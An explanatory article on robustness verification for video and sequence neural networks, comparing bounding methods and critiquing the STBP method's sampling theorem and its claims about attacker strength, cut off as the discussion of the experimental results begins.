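# Verifying the robustness of neural networks that process video and sequences

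## What is proved when a video or sequence model is verified, and why time makes it hard

Robustness verification proves mathematically that a neural network gives the same answer for every input in a stated set. The set usually contains one ordinary input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and everything that small changes can turn it into. Interest in the subject began with adversarial examples, which are inputs that a well-trained network misclassifies even though they differ from normal ones too slightly for a person to notice. Testing cannot rule them out because there are too many possible inputs to try. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images with 784 pixels each. If every pixel may take only two values, there are already 2⁷⁸⁴ images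 to test.

Researchers developed most verification methods on single images. The definitions also allow these methods to be used on video classifiers, speech recognisers and models of sensor readings, whose inputs have a time axis. In practice, the methods that need little computation tend to return bounds too loose to prove anything, and the more precise ones run out of time or memory.

### The models and the property

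A 3D convolutional network, or 3D CNN, slides small filters across the height, the width and the frames of a clip together, so that one filter can respond to motion as well as to shape. Another common design applies an ordinary image network to each frame and passes the resulting feature vectors, in order, to an LSTM (long short-term memory). This is a recurrent network whose gates, values between 0 and 1, set how much of a stored state survives each step. A plain recurrent network has no gates. It carries a hidden state from step to step under one fixed rule, which Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, write essentially as

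hₜ = φ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the state, W and U are weight matrices, b is a constant vector and φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. Attention-based models have no such state. For each position in the sequence, they compute a weighted average over all positions, with weights that are also computed from the input. Nearly all the convolutional networks apply the ReLU, the function max(0, x), to each neuron after a linear layer.

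Formally, a video classifier is a function f that takes an array of C × D × H × W numbers (colour channels, frames, height, width) and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be an input with answer k, and let T(x₀) be the perturbation set, meaning the changed inputs over which the answer must stay the same. The network is robust at x₀ if

fₖ(x) − fⱼ(x) > 0 for every other class j and every x in T(x₀).

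*Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026) applies the same requirement to video and volumetric medical scans. T is usually the ℓ∞ ball, in which each input value may change independently by up to ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 is one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit image. The verifier computes the smallest margin fₖ − fⱼ over T, or a lower bound on it. If the result is positive for every j, the network is robust at x₀.

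This property concerns only one input and its neighbourhood, and it does not require the answer to be right. A network that labels every clip "cycling" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier also proves robust at a given ε. For image classifiers, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports a certified accuracy of 97.77% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, but only about 6% on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels at ε = 1/255.

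For MNIST, an exact solver had ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, a looser calculation was used, and if that also failed to prove the image robust, the image was counted as attackable. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, since some of the images counted as attackable may be robust.

### What a failed proof means

In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) call a verifier sound if the property really holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none. Soundness is essential, because a "robust" result from an unsound verifier gives little more assurance than a test. Soundness can also depend on the arithmetic. Singh and colleagues point out that two earlier verifiers are sound for real numbers but unsound for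 the floating-point arithmetic that computers use.

Most practical methods are sound but incomplete because they compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable output and possibly some unreachable ones. If the whole set lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, so does every reachable output. If part of the set lies on the wrong side, the result is inconclusive, because that part may contain only unreachable outputs.

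A toy network from Singh and colleagues shows how a proof can fail on a robust network when each output score is bounded separately. The network has two inputs, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and two output scores, with calculated ranges of [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. Those ranges allow the first score to fall below the second by as much as 1, so the proof fails, yet no input does this. The first score equals p + q + 1 and the second equals q, where p and q are the same two hidden neurons in both, so the difference is p + 1, and p is never negative. The separate ranges allow q to be 0 in the first score and 2 in the second. When Singh and colleagues bound the difference directly, they get [1, 4], and the proof succeeds.

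A failed proof is therefore different from an attack, which is an actual input that anyone can run through the network to see it fail. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), which describes the current version of a widely used verification tool, treats cases that over-approximation leaves open as "unknown". But Liu and colleagues let an incomplete solver return "violated" for a property that holds, so readers need to check a label in a results table against the method that produced it.

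Complete methods are not always practical because of the ReLU neurons. A neuron whose input interval lies entirely above or entirely below zero acts as a plain linear function. If the interval contains zero, the neuron is unstable: it may be on or off, and an exact method has to consider both cases. With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ combinations. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that finding the smallest harmful input change for a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem. They cite a case where Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could need several hours for a network of 300 neurons with five inputs. Solvers have improved a great deal since then, but the worst case has not improved.

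The robust radius of an input x₀ is the distance from x₀ to the nearest misclassified input. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this radius, and a proof of robustness gives a lower bound. For example, if an attack finds a misclassified input at distance 0.009 and a verifier proves robustness at ε = 0.002, the radius is between 0.002 and 0.009. We cannot tell from these two numbers alone whether the attack was weak or the verifier's bound was loose.

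An attack can miss a harmful change that exists. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight on which a strong gradient-based attack failed at ε = 0.1, with 200 steps and ten random restarts. Exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network classify it as a two. Attacks on video have the same limitation. Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent to find the sensitive regions of a clip in space and another to find them in time, aiming to cause an error with as small a change as possible. They tested this attack on four action-recognition models. Each success puts an upper limit on the robust radius of one clip, but a smaller harmful change may still exist.

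### Four ways to compute a bound

A small function is enough to compare the basic tools. It takes two inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1], computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, applies the ReLU to each, and adds the results to get s. The true range of s is [0, 2].

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a separate lower and upper bound for each neuron from layer to layer. For a linear layer it is convenient to store the interval as a centre μ and a radius r, half the interval's width. If the layer computes Wx + b, then

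μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive. For a ReLU, the new bounds are simply max(0, lower) and max(0, upper). In the example both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so h₁ and h₂ each get the interval [−2, 2]. After the ReLU each has [0, 2], and s gets [0, 4]. The upper bound is twice the true maximum, because s = 4 would need h₁ and h₂ to be 2 at the same moment, hence x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1 together.

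IBP's advantage is that it needs little computation, which Gowal and colleagues put at two ordinary passes through the network. How loose its bounds are depends on the network as much as on the method. Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained against its own IBP bounds adapts until those bounds become fairly tight, and training this way let them reach 97.77% on MNIST even though IBP is a crude method.

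Linear relaxation keeps more information. Instead of a box, it encloses each nonlinear function between straight lines. Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies in [−1, 2]. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (−1, 0) and (2, 2). The three lines form a triangle, and the enclosure is loosest at x = 0, where the true output is 0 but the upper bound is 2/3. For a general interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable and the upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l), while a stable neuron needs no relaxation.

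DeepPoly, the method of Singh and colleagues, keeps only one of the two lower lines per neuron, because keeping both can double the number of combined constraints with every neuron that enters a sum. It picks the line that leaves the smaller area. On [−1, 2], the full triangle has area 1, the version with y ≥ x has area 1.5 and the version with y ≥ 0 has area 3, so DeepPoly picks y ≥ x. The IBP box has area 6. However, the line y ≥ x allows an output of −1, which no ReLU can produce and which IBP excludes, so a smaller area does not make every bound better. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) therefore reserves "strictly tighter" for pairs of methods where every bound of one is at least as good as the other's, and can prove this for only a few pairs.

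The gain comes from tracing the lines back to the input, a procedure called back-substitution. In the example h₁ and h₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU output is at most h/2 + 1. Hence

s ≤ h₁/2 + h₂/2 + 2 = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two occurrences of x₂ cancel. IBP cannot do this because it has only the two neurons' separate ranges when it adds them. In a deep network, the verifier repeats the replacement layer by layer until only input values remain. For an upper bound, it substitutes the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The result is a linear expression a·x + c, whose largest value over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is a·x₀ + c + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for other norms.

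CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, extends the same scheme to smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, which recurrent networks use. In 2018 it ran in about a minute on one processor core for a network of over 10,000 neurons.

The bound of 3 is still looser than the true maximum of 2. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains the gap. Each upper line touches its own ReLU only at the ends of the interval, at h = −2 or h = 2, and h₁ and h₂ can never both be at an end. The combined line x₁ + 2 is therefore above the true function everywhere, here by at least 1. The paper's method computes the smallest gap with an integer-programming solver and subtracts it. Here that gives x₁ + 1, and so s ≤ 2, which is exact. However, this adds an optimisation problem to a calculation that previously took little compute.

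A star set is a centre c plus a weighted sum of basis arrays v₁, …, vₘ, where the weights α must satisfy linear constraints Cα ≤ d. In the example, the pair (h₁, h₂) is the star x₁(1, 1) + x₂(1, −1) with both weights in [−1, 1], which preserves the fact that both sums depend on the same x₁ and x₂. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version for images, and the definition in Tumlin and colleagues also covers video arrays. A linear layer maps a star exactly. It is applied in full to the centre and without its constant term to each basis array, and the constraints stay the same. At an unstable ReLU, the exact method splits the star in two, one part for each sign of the neuron's input, while the approximate method keeps a single star and confines the neuron's output to the triangle. The exact result always lies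 inside the approximate one, which lies inside those of the "relaxed" variants, as *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) explains.

A Lipschitz bound ignores the shape of the set. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of f if ‖f(v) − f(w)‖ ≤ L‖v − w‖ for all inputs v and w, so the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. Distances are usually Euclidean. A simple L for a whole network is the product of each layer's largest stretching factor, since a ReLU never increases distances. In the example the factors are √2 and √2, so L = 2. Every point in the input square is within √2 of its centre, where s is 0, so s stays within ±2.83.

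A classifier is certified against any input change whose Euclidean length is less than the margin between its top two scores divided by √2·L. With a margin of 3 and L = 10, no change shorter than 0.21 can alter the answer.

| Method | Range for s (truth: [0, 2]) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [0, 4] | about two passes through the network |
| Linear relaxation with back-substitution | [0, 3] | a trace back to the input for every neuron that needs bounds |
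| Approximate star | [0, 3] | linear programs, one new weight per unstable neuron |
| Exact star | [0, 2] | up to a doubling of the number of stars per unstable neuron |
| Lipschitz bound | [−2.83, 2.83] | one stretching factor per layer |

The ranking is for this function only. The Lipschitz bound beats back-substitution at the upper end here and loses badly at the lower end.

### What time adds

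The first difficulty is size, which affects every method. Even a tiny colour clip of 30 frames at 32 × 32 pixels has 3 × 30 × 32 × 32 = 92,160 input values, against 784 for an MNIST image. A star set that lets each value vary needs 92,160 basis arrays, each the size of the clip, or about 8.5 billion numbers if the program stores them in full. Size also weakens the Lipschitz certificate, because an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in n dimensions has corners at Euclidean distance ε√n from its centre, and √n is 28 for the MNIST image and 304 for the clip. The certificate of 0.21 from above therefore covers ε up to about 0.0076 on the image but only 0.0007 on the clip.

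Varghese and colleagues tested plain IBP on six models for video or volumetric data. At ε = 0.01, it certified no test input for any of them. On the 30-frame clips from a five-class version of UCF-101, an action-recognition dataset, the network classified 74.41% correctly, but certified accuracy was zero at ε = 0.001 and 20.03% at ε = 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness step.

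But size does not explain all of this. The smallest model in the comparison takes five frames of 8 × 8 pixels, or only 320 values. IBP certified 1.2% of its inputs at ε = 0.001, but 53.2% for a model of the same design with 7,840 input values, so the weights evidently matter a great deal. Varghese and colleagues write that for D frames and input dimension d the bounds grow as O(Dᵈ), which looks far too strong. By the IBP formula, the radius at a first-layer neuron is ε times the sum of its absolute weights, so if the weights are of similar size, the radius grows in proportion to the number of values the neuron covers. The growth is multiplied from layer to layer.

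Neighbouring frames are also correlated. They mostly show the same scene, and a scratch on the lens or a sticker on a road sign appears in all of them. The ℓ∞ ball contains such changes, but it also contains flicker in which every pixel of every frame changes independently. If a filter detects motion by subtracting one frame from the next, independent changes can shift its output by up to 2ε, while a shared perturbation, equal in both frames, leaves the output unchanged.

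For a single first-layer neuron, the interval under the ℓ∞ ball is already exact, so shrinking it requires a narrower perturbation set rather than a better bounding method. A proof for the full ball also covers every narrower set inside it, which makes it preferable whenever a verifier can produce one, but on video verifiers usually can't.

Recurrent networks are also hard to verify because they use the same weights repeatedly. Verifiers usually unroll the loop, rewriting the network as a feed-forward one with a copy of the cell for each time step. A 30-step sequence becomes at least 30 layers, all with the same matrix W, so any looseness W causes in the bounds is introduced again at each step.

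The effect is easiest to see in a recurrence with no nonlinearity whatever. Let the state consist of two values, u and v, and let each step rotate it by 45 degrees:

u′ = 0.707u − 0.707v and v′ = 0.707u + 0.707v.

Suppose both values start in [−0.01, 0.01], which forms a square around zero. Rotation preserves lengths, so the square turns without growing. At odd steps its corners lie on the axes, 0.0141 from zero, and at even steps it matches its original outline. IBP draws an upright box around the tilted square and then rotates the whole box, including the corners that the square doesn't reach. Each step therefore changes the radius from r to 0.707r + 0.707r, or √2 times r. The radius doubles every two steps, reaching 0.32 after ten steps, which is 32 times the true value, and about 328 after thirty.

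The other tools handle this case well. Back-substitution multiplies the ten rotations together before computing any range, and returns the exact range, ±0.01. The Lipschitz constant of a rotation is 1, so the Lipschitz bound stays at 0.0141 however many rotations are applied.

When each step contains a ReLU or a tanh, tracing bounds back to the start only partly prevents them from loosening. Each unstable neuron adds a relaxation gap that depends on the width of its input interval. For a ReLU, the gap is 2/3 on [−1, 2] and 4/3 on [−2, 4], so loose bounds at one step produce a looser relaxation at the next. Tracing back also takes more computation as the sequence gets longer. A verifier that computes bounds at all 30 steps by tracing each back to the start passes through 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 copies of the cell, while IBP passes through 30.

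Some of the growth in the bounds may also be real. Hamelbeck and Schiffer note that feedback can progressively amplify a small disturbance, in which case no single Lipschitz constant holds for sequences of every length. If the network multiplies a state by 1.2 at each step, the state is about six times larger after ten steps. A wide bound at the last step does not show how much of the growth is real.

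The last difficulty is multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. A ReLU depends on one variable, and a few straight lines enclose it well. When an LSTM multiplies a gate by a state, the verifier has to enclose a curved surface over two variables. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepPoly as exact on the linear parts of an LSTM but less precise on the nonlinear parts, where polyhedral bounds are harder to compute than in feed-forward networks. Attention also multiplies input-dependent quantities, and it passes some of them through a softmax, which couples every position to every other.

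If a gate g lies in [0.2, 0.8] and a state c lies in [−1, 1], treating them separately allows any product between −0.8 and 0.8. But if the gate closes as the state rises, say g = 0.5 − 0.3c, the product never exceeds 0.21. An LSTM computes three such products per memory cell at every time step, and two of them feed the cell state that the next step starts from.

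## STBP: an exact first layer and cheaper bounds after it

Spatio-Temporal Bound Propagation (STBP), which Varghese and colleagues published in June 2026, tightens the first-layer bounds of a 3D CNN by narrowing the perturbation set. The user states which input values must change together, for example the same pixel in consecutive frames. STBP then computes the exact range of each first-layer neuron over the smaller set. From the second layer on, it uses looser bounds that take less computation.

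### From constraints to exact bounds

Let δ₁, …, δₙ be the changes to the n input values of a clip. The user describes the perturbation set with constraints of these forms:

- bounded: −εᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ εᵢ
- shared: δᵢ = δⱼ for a linked pair of positions i and j
- fixed: δᵢ = 0

To describe a scratch on the lens, the user links each scratched pixel to the same pixel in every other frame and holds all other pixels constant. For a sticker on a moving road sign, the user can link pixels along the sign's path from frame to frame.

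STBP first eliminates the equalities. Linked positions form a group, and a single variable sᵣ replaces all the changes in group r. The group's limit εᵣ is the smallest limit of any position in it. In a colour clip with 30 frames of 32 × 32 pixels, linking every pixel across all frames reduces the number of separate changes from 92,160 to 3,072.

The next step adds up weights. A first-layer neuron with weights w₁, …, wₙ changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Since the changes within a group are equal, this is the same as α₁s₁ + … + α_q s_q, where q is the number of groups and αᵣ is the sum of the neuron's weights over group r. If z is the neuron's value before the ReLU on the unchanged clip, Theorem 1 of the paper gives its exact range as

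z ± (ε₁|α₁| + … + ε_q|α_q|).

The bounds are exact because each term αᵣsᵣ has its own variable and can reach its maximum without affecting the others. That maximum is εᵣ|αᵣ|, reached at sᵣ = εᵣ if αᵣ is positive and at sᵣ = −εᵣ if αᵣ is negative. Choosing every sᵣ this way attains the upper bound, and reversing every sign attains the lower one. Without any links, each α is a single weight and the formula is the one IBP uses.

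Suppose a neuron covers one pixel in three consecutive frames, with weights 2, −1 and 1, and the pixel can change by at most ε = 0.1 in each frame. If the frames change independently, the worst case is +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, which moves the neuron's value by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. If all three frames must change by the same amount s, the value moves by 2s − s + s = 2s, so its range shrinks from ±0.4 to ±0.2.

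Within one group, let P be the sum of the positive weights and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights. Independent changes move the neuron by up to ε(P + N) and a shared change by up to ε|P − N|, so the gain from sharing is 2ε times the smaller of P and N. In the example, P is 3 and N is 1, so the gain is 0.2. Varghese and colleagues prove that the gain is positive whenever two linked weights have opposite signs. There is no gain if the weights within each group all have the same sign, as in a filter that averages several frames. A filter that subtracts one frame from the next has P = N, so a shared change cancels completely. How much STBP helps at the first layer therefore depends on how many of the network's filters respond to change over time.

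Plain IBP can also handle fixed inputs, by giving them an interval of width zero. Confining the perturbation to a small patch tightens either method's bounds, with or without Theorem 1.

The calculation takes very little compute. Varghese and colleagues give its general complexity as O(m·q) for m neurons and q groups. When the links run through all frames, α is the filter summed along its time axis, and one convolution with the absolute values of the summed weights gives every radius. Linear programming would give the same bounds but would require solving two programs per neuron.

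### Why the gain stops at the first ReLU

Theorem 1 is exact for each neuron separately, but not for the layer as a whole. Suppose neuron A has the weights 2, −1 and 1 from the example, and neuron B covers the same pixel with weights 1, 2 and −1. Both equal 1 on the unchanged clip and 1 + 2s under a shared change s, so both lie in [0.8, 1.2]. These values are all positive, so the ReLU does not change them. If a neuron in the next layer computes A − B, its true value is 0 for every permitted s. But STBP keeps only the two intervals, which allow A to be 1.2 while B is 0.8, so IBP returns bounds of ±0.4.

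Varghese and colleagues find that applying the closed formula to later layers does not tighten the bounds further. After the first ReLU, each neuron has an independent interval, so the formula has no links between neurons left to use and reduces to IBP.

The ReLU also breaks the equalities between changes. When every frame of a clip changes equally, the outputs of a filter sliding along the time axis all shift by the same amount, except at the ends of the clip, where the filter may overlap the padding. Suppose two of these outputs are 0.1 and −0.1, and both shift by 0.05 to become 0.15 and −0.05. After the ReLU, the first activation rises from 0.1 to 0.15, while the second stays at 0. Even a verifier that kept track of the original links therefore could not simply treat the activations as linked and apply Theorem 1 again.

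Linear layers with no ReLU between them avoid this problem because the verifier can multiply their weight matrices together and treat them as one layer. Batch normalisation, a rescaling step that becomes linear after training, is a common example because it often directly follows a convolution.

### The comparison with zonotopes

Varghese and colleagues also claim that their bounds are tighter than those of zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, variables that range over [−1, 1]. Neurons can share symbols, so a zonotope keeps dependencies between neurons that separate intervals lose. The effect of a linear layer on a zonotope can be computed exactly. Singh, Gehr and colleagues built the verifier DeepZ on zonotopes in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), and the same group later developed DeepPoly.

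We can test the claim on the neuron with weights 2, −1 and 1. Since the three frames must change equally, give them one common symbol e, so that their pixel values are x₁ + 0.1e, x₂ + 0.1e and x₃ + 0.1e. The neuron's value is then

z + 0.2e − 0.1e + 0.1e = z + 0.2e,

and its range is z ± 0.2, exactly as in STBP. In general the coefficient of the symbol for group r is εᵣαᵣ, and adding up the absolute coefficients gives Theorem 1. With three separate symbols the zonotope gives ±0.4, but that is the correct answer for a different perturbation set.

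So the gain comes from stating the constraint. Any verifier that treats linear functions of the input exactly can have it, including back-substitution. Even IBP can, if the links are written as an extra linear layer that copies 3,072 values into 92,160 positions and the program merges that layer with the first convolution. (IBP gains nothing if it processes the two layers one after the other, because it then has separate intervals for the copies.)

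Beyond the first layer, a zonotope can be tighter than STBP followed by IBP. In the example with neurons A and B, both values are 1 + 0.2e, and their difference is exactly 0. At an unstable ReLU whose input x has the range [l, u], DeepZ replaces the output with

λx + μ + μ·e_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(2(u − l)).

On [−1, 2] this is 2x/3 + 1/3 + e_new/3. The old symbols remain inside x, scaled by 2/3, and the new symbol covers the error. The zonotope's bounds are not always tighter than IBP's, because the expression, like DeepPoly's lower line, can be negative. Here it falls as low as −2/3 at x = −1, while IBP excludes negative values.

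The better argument for STBP is that it needs less memory and time. After the first layer, STBP with IBP stores two numbers per neuron. DeepZ stores a coefficient for every symbol that a neuron depends on and adds one symbol per unstable ReLU. Larger perturbations make more ReLUs unstable, so they also take longer to verify. Singh and colleagues report average times of 5, 7 and 17 seconds per image at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for an MNIST network with 34,688 hidden neurons. A network with 88,500 took 133 seconds at ε = 0.1. Both networks take single images of 784 pixels. A video network whose first layer applies 16 filters at every position of the 30-frame clip has 491,520 neurons in that layer. With 3,072 shared symbols, a full table of coefficients for the layer has about 1.5 billion entries. A program can skip most of them in the first layer, because a small filter covers few pixels, but it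 can skip fewer in deeper layers, where each neuron depends on more of the clip.

### The two sound continuations

STBP-IBP, the simplest option for the later layers, passes STBP's exact first-layer intervals to ordinary IBP. Narrowing the intervals given to IBP never widens the ones it produces, so STBP-IBP is never looser than IBP on the same perturbation set. From the second layer on, it propagates intervals as loosely as IBP does.

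STBP-Lipschitz multiplies the stretching factors of the remaining linear layers to get a Lipschitz constant L for everything after the first layer. Let d be the number of first-layer neurons and R the largest radius among their intervals. The corners of the first-layer box are at most √d·R from its centre in Euclidean distance, so the outputs move by at most

L·√d·R.

Theorem 2 of the paper gives this bound for the ℓ∞ ball, but its proof uses only the first-layer box, so the bound also holds for shared perturbations.

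With d = 10,000, R = 0.01 and L = 2, the factor √d is 100 and each class score may move by up to 2. The correct class then needs a lead of more than √2 × 2, or about 2.83, which is a large margin given that no first-layer value has moved by more than 0.01.

The √d factor can be avoided when most neurons hardly change. Suppose the perturbation is a small patch that reaches only 100 of the 10,000 neurons. The box then has zero width in the other 9,900 directions, and its corners are at most √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 from the centre. The scores can change by at most 0.2, but the formula in Theorem 2 still gives a bound of 2. Elsewhere in the paper, Varghese and colleagues describe a rule that scales the Euclidean length of the whole list of radii. Both the formula and this rule are sound, but the rule gives the smaller bound of 0.2.

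The same choice determines whether the exact first layer helps here. If shared changes halve the radii of 9,999 neurons but the last neuron is an averaging filter with radius 0.01, R is still 0.01 and the Theorem 2 bound does not improve, even though the Euclidean length of the radii falls by almost half.

After the first layer, neither IBP nor the Lipschitz bound is tighter for every network. If the rest of the network copies one first-layer neuron, IBP gives ±0.01, while the Lipschitz bound with L = 1 and d = 10,000 gives ±1. For repeated rotations, the Lipschitz bound is tighter. STBP-Lipschitz tends to suit networks whose layers have small stretching factors, which training can encourage.

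### Sampling on an ellipsoid

The third continuation, STBP-LJ, estimates output ranges by sampling and does not produce a proof. It encloses the first-layer box in its Löwner–John ellipsoid, the smallest-volume ellipsoid that contains the box. For a box with radii r₁, …, r_d, this ellipsoid has half-axes √d·r₁, …, √d·r_d. The program picks N random points on the ellipsoid's surface, runs each through the rest of the network, and records the smallest and largest value of every output. This takes N partial forward passes, and one experiment used N = 75.

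Varghese and colleagues state that finite sampling is not sound, and they present STBP-LJ as an empirical estimate of how tight a bound could be. A linear example shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose an output is the sum of 10,000 first-layer values, each free to move by ±0.01, so that the true range of the sum is ±100. At a random point on the ellipsoid's surface, each value deviates by about 0.01 up or down, and the deviations mostly cancel. The sum is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the largest of 75 samples is typically about 2.4. The sampled range is about a fortieth of the true one.

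More samples would reduce this error, but even complete coverage of the surface would not make the method sound. According to Theorem 3 of the paper, if the sampled outputs enclose all outputs from the surface, they also enclose all outputs from the reachable set inside it. The proof in the appendix relies on the false claim that a continuous function on a closed, bounded set always takes its largest and smallest values on the boundary. The function does take these values somewhere in the set, but that may well be in the interior.

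A small ReLU network shows the failure. Take two first-layer values z₁ and z₂, and let the rest of the network compute

f(z) = −|z₁| − |z₂|.

This is a ReLU network because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). Suppose the first-layer box is the square with corners (±0.707, ±0.707), so its Löwner–John ellipsoid is the unit disc. On the disc's boundary, |z₁| + |z₂| ranges from 1 on the axes to √2 on the diagonals, so the output, −(|z₁| + |z₂|), ranges from −√2 to −1. At the centre, the output is 0. The unchanged clip maps to the centre, so even its output falls outside the supposedly sound bounds.

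The same effect can certify a network that is not robust. Let the lead of the correct class be

|z₁ − 0.3| + |z₂| − 0.1.

For the unchanged clip, at z = (0, 0), the lead is 0.2 and the answer is correct. On the circle the lead is never below 0.6, so checking every boundary point would find no wrong answers. But at (0.3, 0), well inside the square, the lead is −0.1. If the two first-layer neurons take separate inputs, a permitted perturbation reaches that point and changes the answer.

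Checking only the boundary of the input set is sound for some networks. In *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023) prove this for homeomorphisms, which are continuous one-to-one maps with a continuous inverse. A homeomorphism maps the boundary of the input set onto the boundary of the output set, but it needs as many outputs as inputs. A weaker condition is that the network be an open map, which sends open sets to open sets. Every boundary point of the output set then comes only from boundary points of the input set. Liang and colleagues obtain open maps by using layers no wider than the one before, linear parts that reach every point of the next layer, and strictly increasing activation functions.

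The counterexample widens from two values to four neurons and uses the ReLU, which is flat below zero. It still works with a leaky ReLU, which is strictly increasing because it has a small slope a below zero. The two leaky terms for z sum to (1 − a)|z|, and the largest value still lies at the centre. Widening alone is therefore enough to break the argument, and convolutional networks often widen when a layer adds channels.

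There are also guarantees for finite boundary samples. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, consider samples on a smooth boundary that leave no boundary point farther than δ from a sample. (The convex hull is the smallest convex set around the outputs.) If L bounds how fast the function changes, H bounds how fast its derivative changes, and a ball of radius r can roll along the boundary on both sides, the error in the convex hull is at most

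½(L/r + H)δ².

The function must be differentiable, and its derivative must map onto the whole output space at every point. A ReLU network has kinks where no derivative exists, so the theorem does not apply to it. Sampling would be impractical anyway, because covering the unit sphere in 100 dimensions so that every point is within 0.5 of a sample takes more than 2⁹⁹ samples.

For future work, Varghese and colleagues propose ways to make the sampling sound, such as spreading the points systematically over the sphere or evaluating the network at all the corners of the first-layer set. Neither is enough by itself. In the square above, all four corners give f = −1.41, but the maximum is 0. Widening the sampled range by a Lipschitz margin can work if the margin covers the distance from the samples to every other point in the set, both in the interior and on the surface.

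The appendix also describes the result of finite sampling as a conservative over-approximation that tightens as the samples become denser. This contradicts the warning in the main text and is wrong, because adding a sample can only widen the range between the smallest and largest outputs or leave it unchanged. The surface of the ellipsoid also touches the box only at its corners, so nearly every sampled point is one that no permitted input can produce. The estimate can therefore miss real outputs and include impossible ones, so it can't prove that the network is robust or that an attack exists.

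### Shared perturbations describe a weaker attacker

Varghese and colleagues can certify only very small values of ε on video. They explain this by saying that shared and patch-based constraints give a "strictly more powerful adversary" than independent changes to each pixel, and they repeat the point among the paper's limitations. But earlier in the paper they say that the attack strength may be lower, and in the appendix they say that the structure leaves the attacker fewer degrees of freedom.

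At equal ε, the second view is right. Every shared perturbation belongs to the ℓ∞ ball, so an attacker restricted to shared changes has fewer options. The correct class's smallest lead is therefore at least as large over the shared set as over the ball. A proof for the shared set does not establish robustness to flicker.

Suppose the neuron with weights 2, −1 and 1 computes the lead of the correct class, and this lead is 0.3 on the unchanged clip. Shared changes of up to 0.1 can reduce it only to 0.1, so the clip is certified against them. An attacker who can change the frames separately can choose −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, which reduces the lead by 0.4 and makes the answer wrong. These changes are within the ℓ∞ ball of the same ε, so the certificate for shared changes doesn't extend to that ball.

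Shared constraints therefore cannot explain the small certified ε. With an exact verifier, adding them can only raise certified accuracy or leave it unchanged. The size of the clips and the loose bounds in later layers are better explanations, and Varghese and colleagues also mention both.

The opposite claim has some basis when the independent changes are random noise, because random changes largely cancel and a deliberately chosen shared change does not. This comparison doesn't apply to certificates, because verification over the ℓ∞ ball considers the worst independent change. The subset argument also requires the same ε for both sets. If shared changes can reach 0.2 but the ℓ∞ ball has radius 0.1, neither set contains the other.

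Exact equality is hard to satisfy in real footage, because light changes from frame to frame and a moving sticker does not fall on whole pixels. A looser set would let each input change by a shared amount of up to ε plus an individual amount of up to η. The first layer would still be easy to bound exactly, because the individual part just adds η times the sum of the absolute weights. For the neuron with weights 2, −1 and 1, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01 give ±(0.2 + 0.04), or ±0.24.

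## What the STBP experiments show

Varghese and colleagues report certified accuracy for six networks and compare STBP with another verifier on a seventh. Certified accuracy can rise in these experiments either because the bounds are tighter or because the attacker is allowed to change less of the input, and the paper's summary figures do not separate these two causes.

### Small networks on reduced data

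Two of the networks classify toy clips, which Varghese and colleagues made by joining MNIST digits into short sequences and applying fixed transformations. One network takes 5 frames of 8 × 8 pixels and classifies 93.1% of unperturbed clips correctly. The other takes 10 frames of 28 × 28 pixels and classifies 91.3% correctly.

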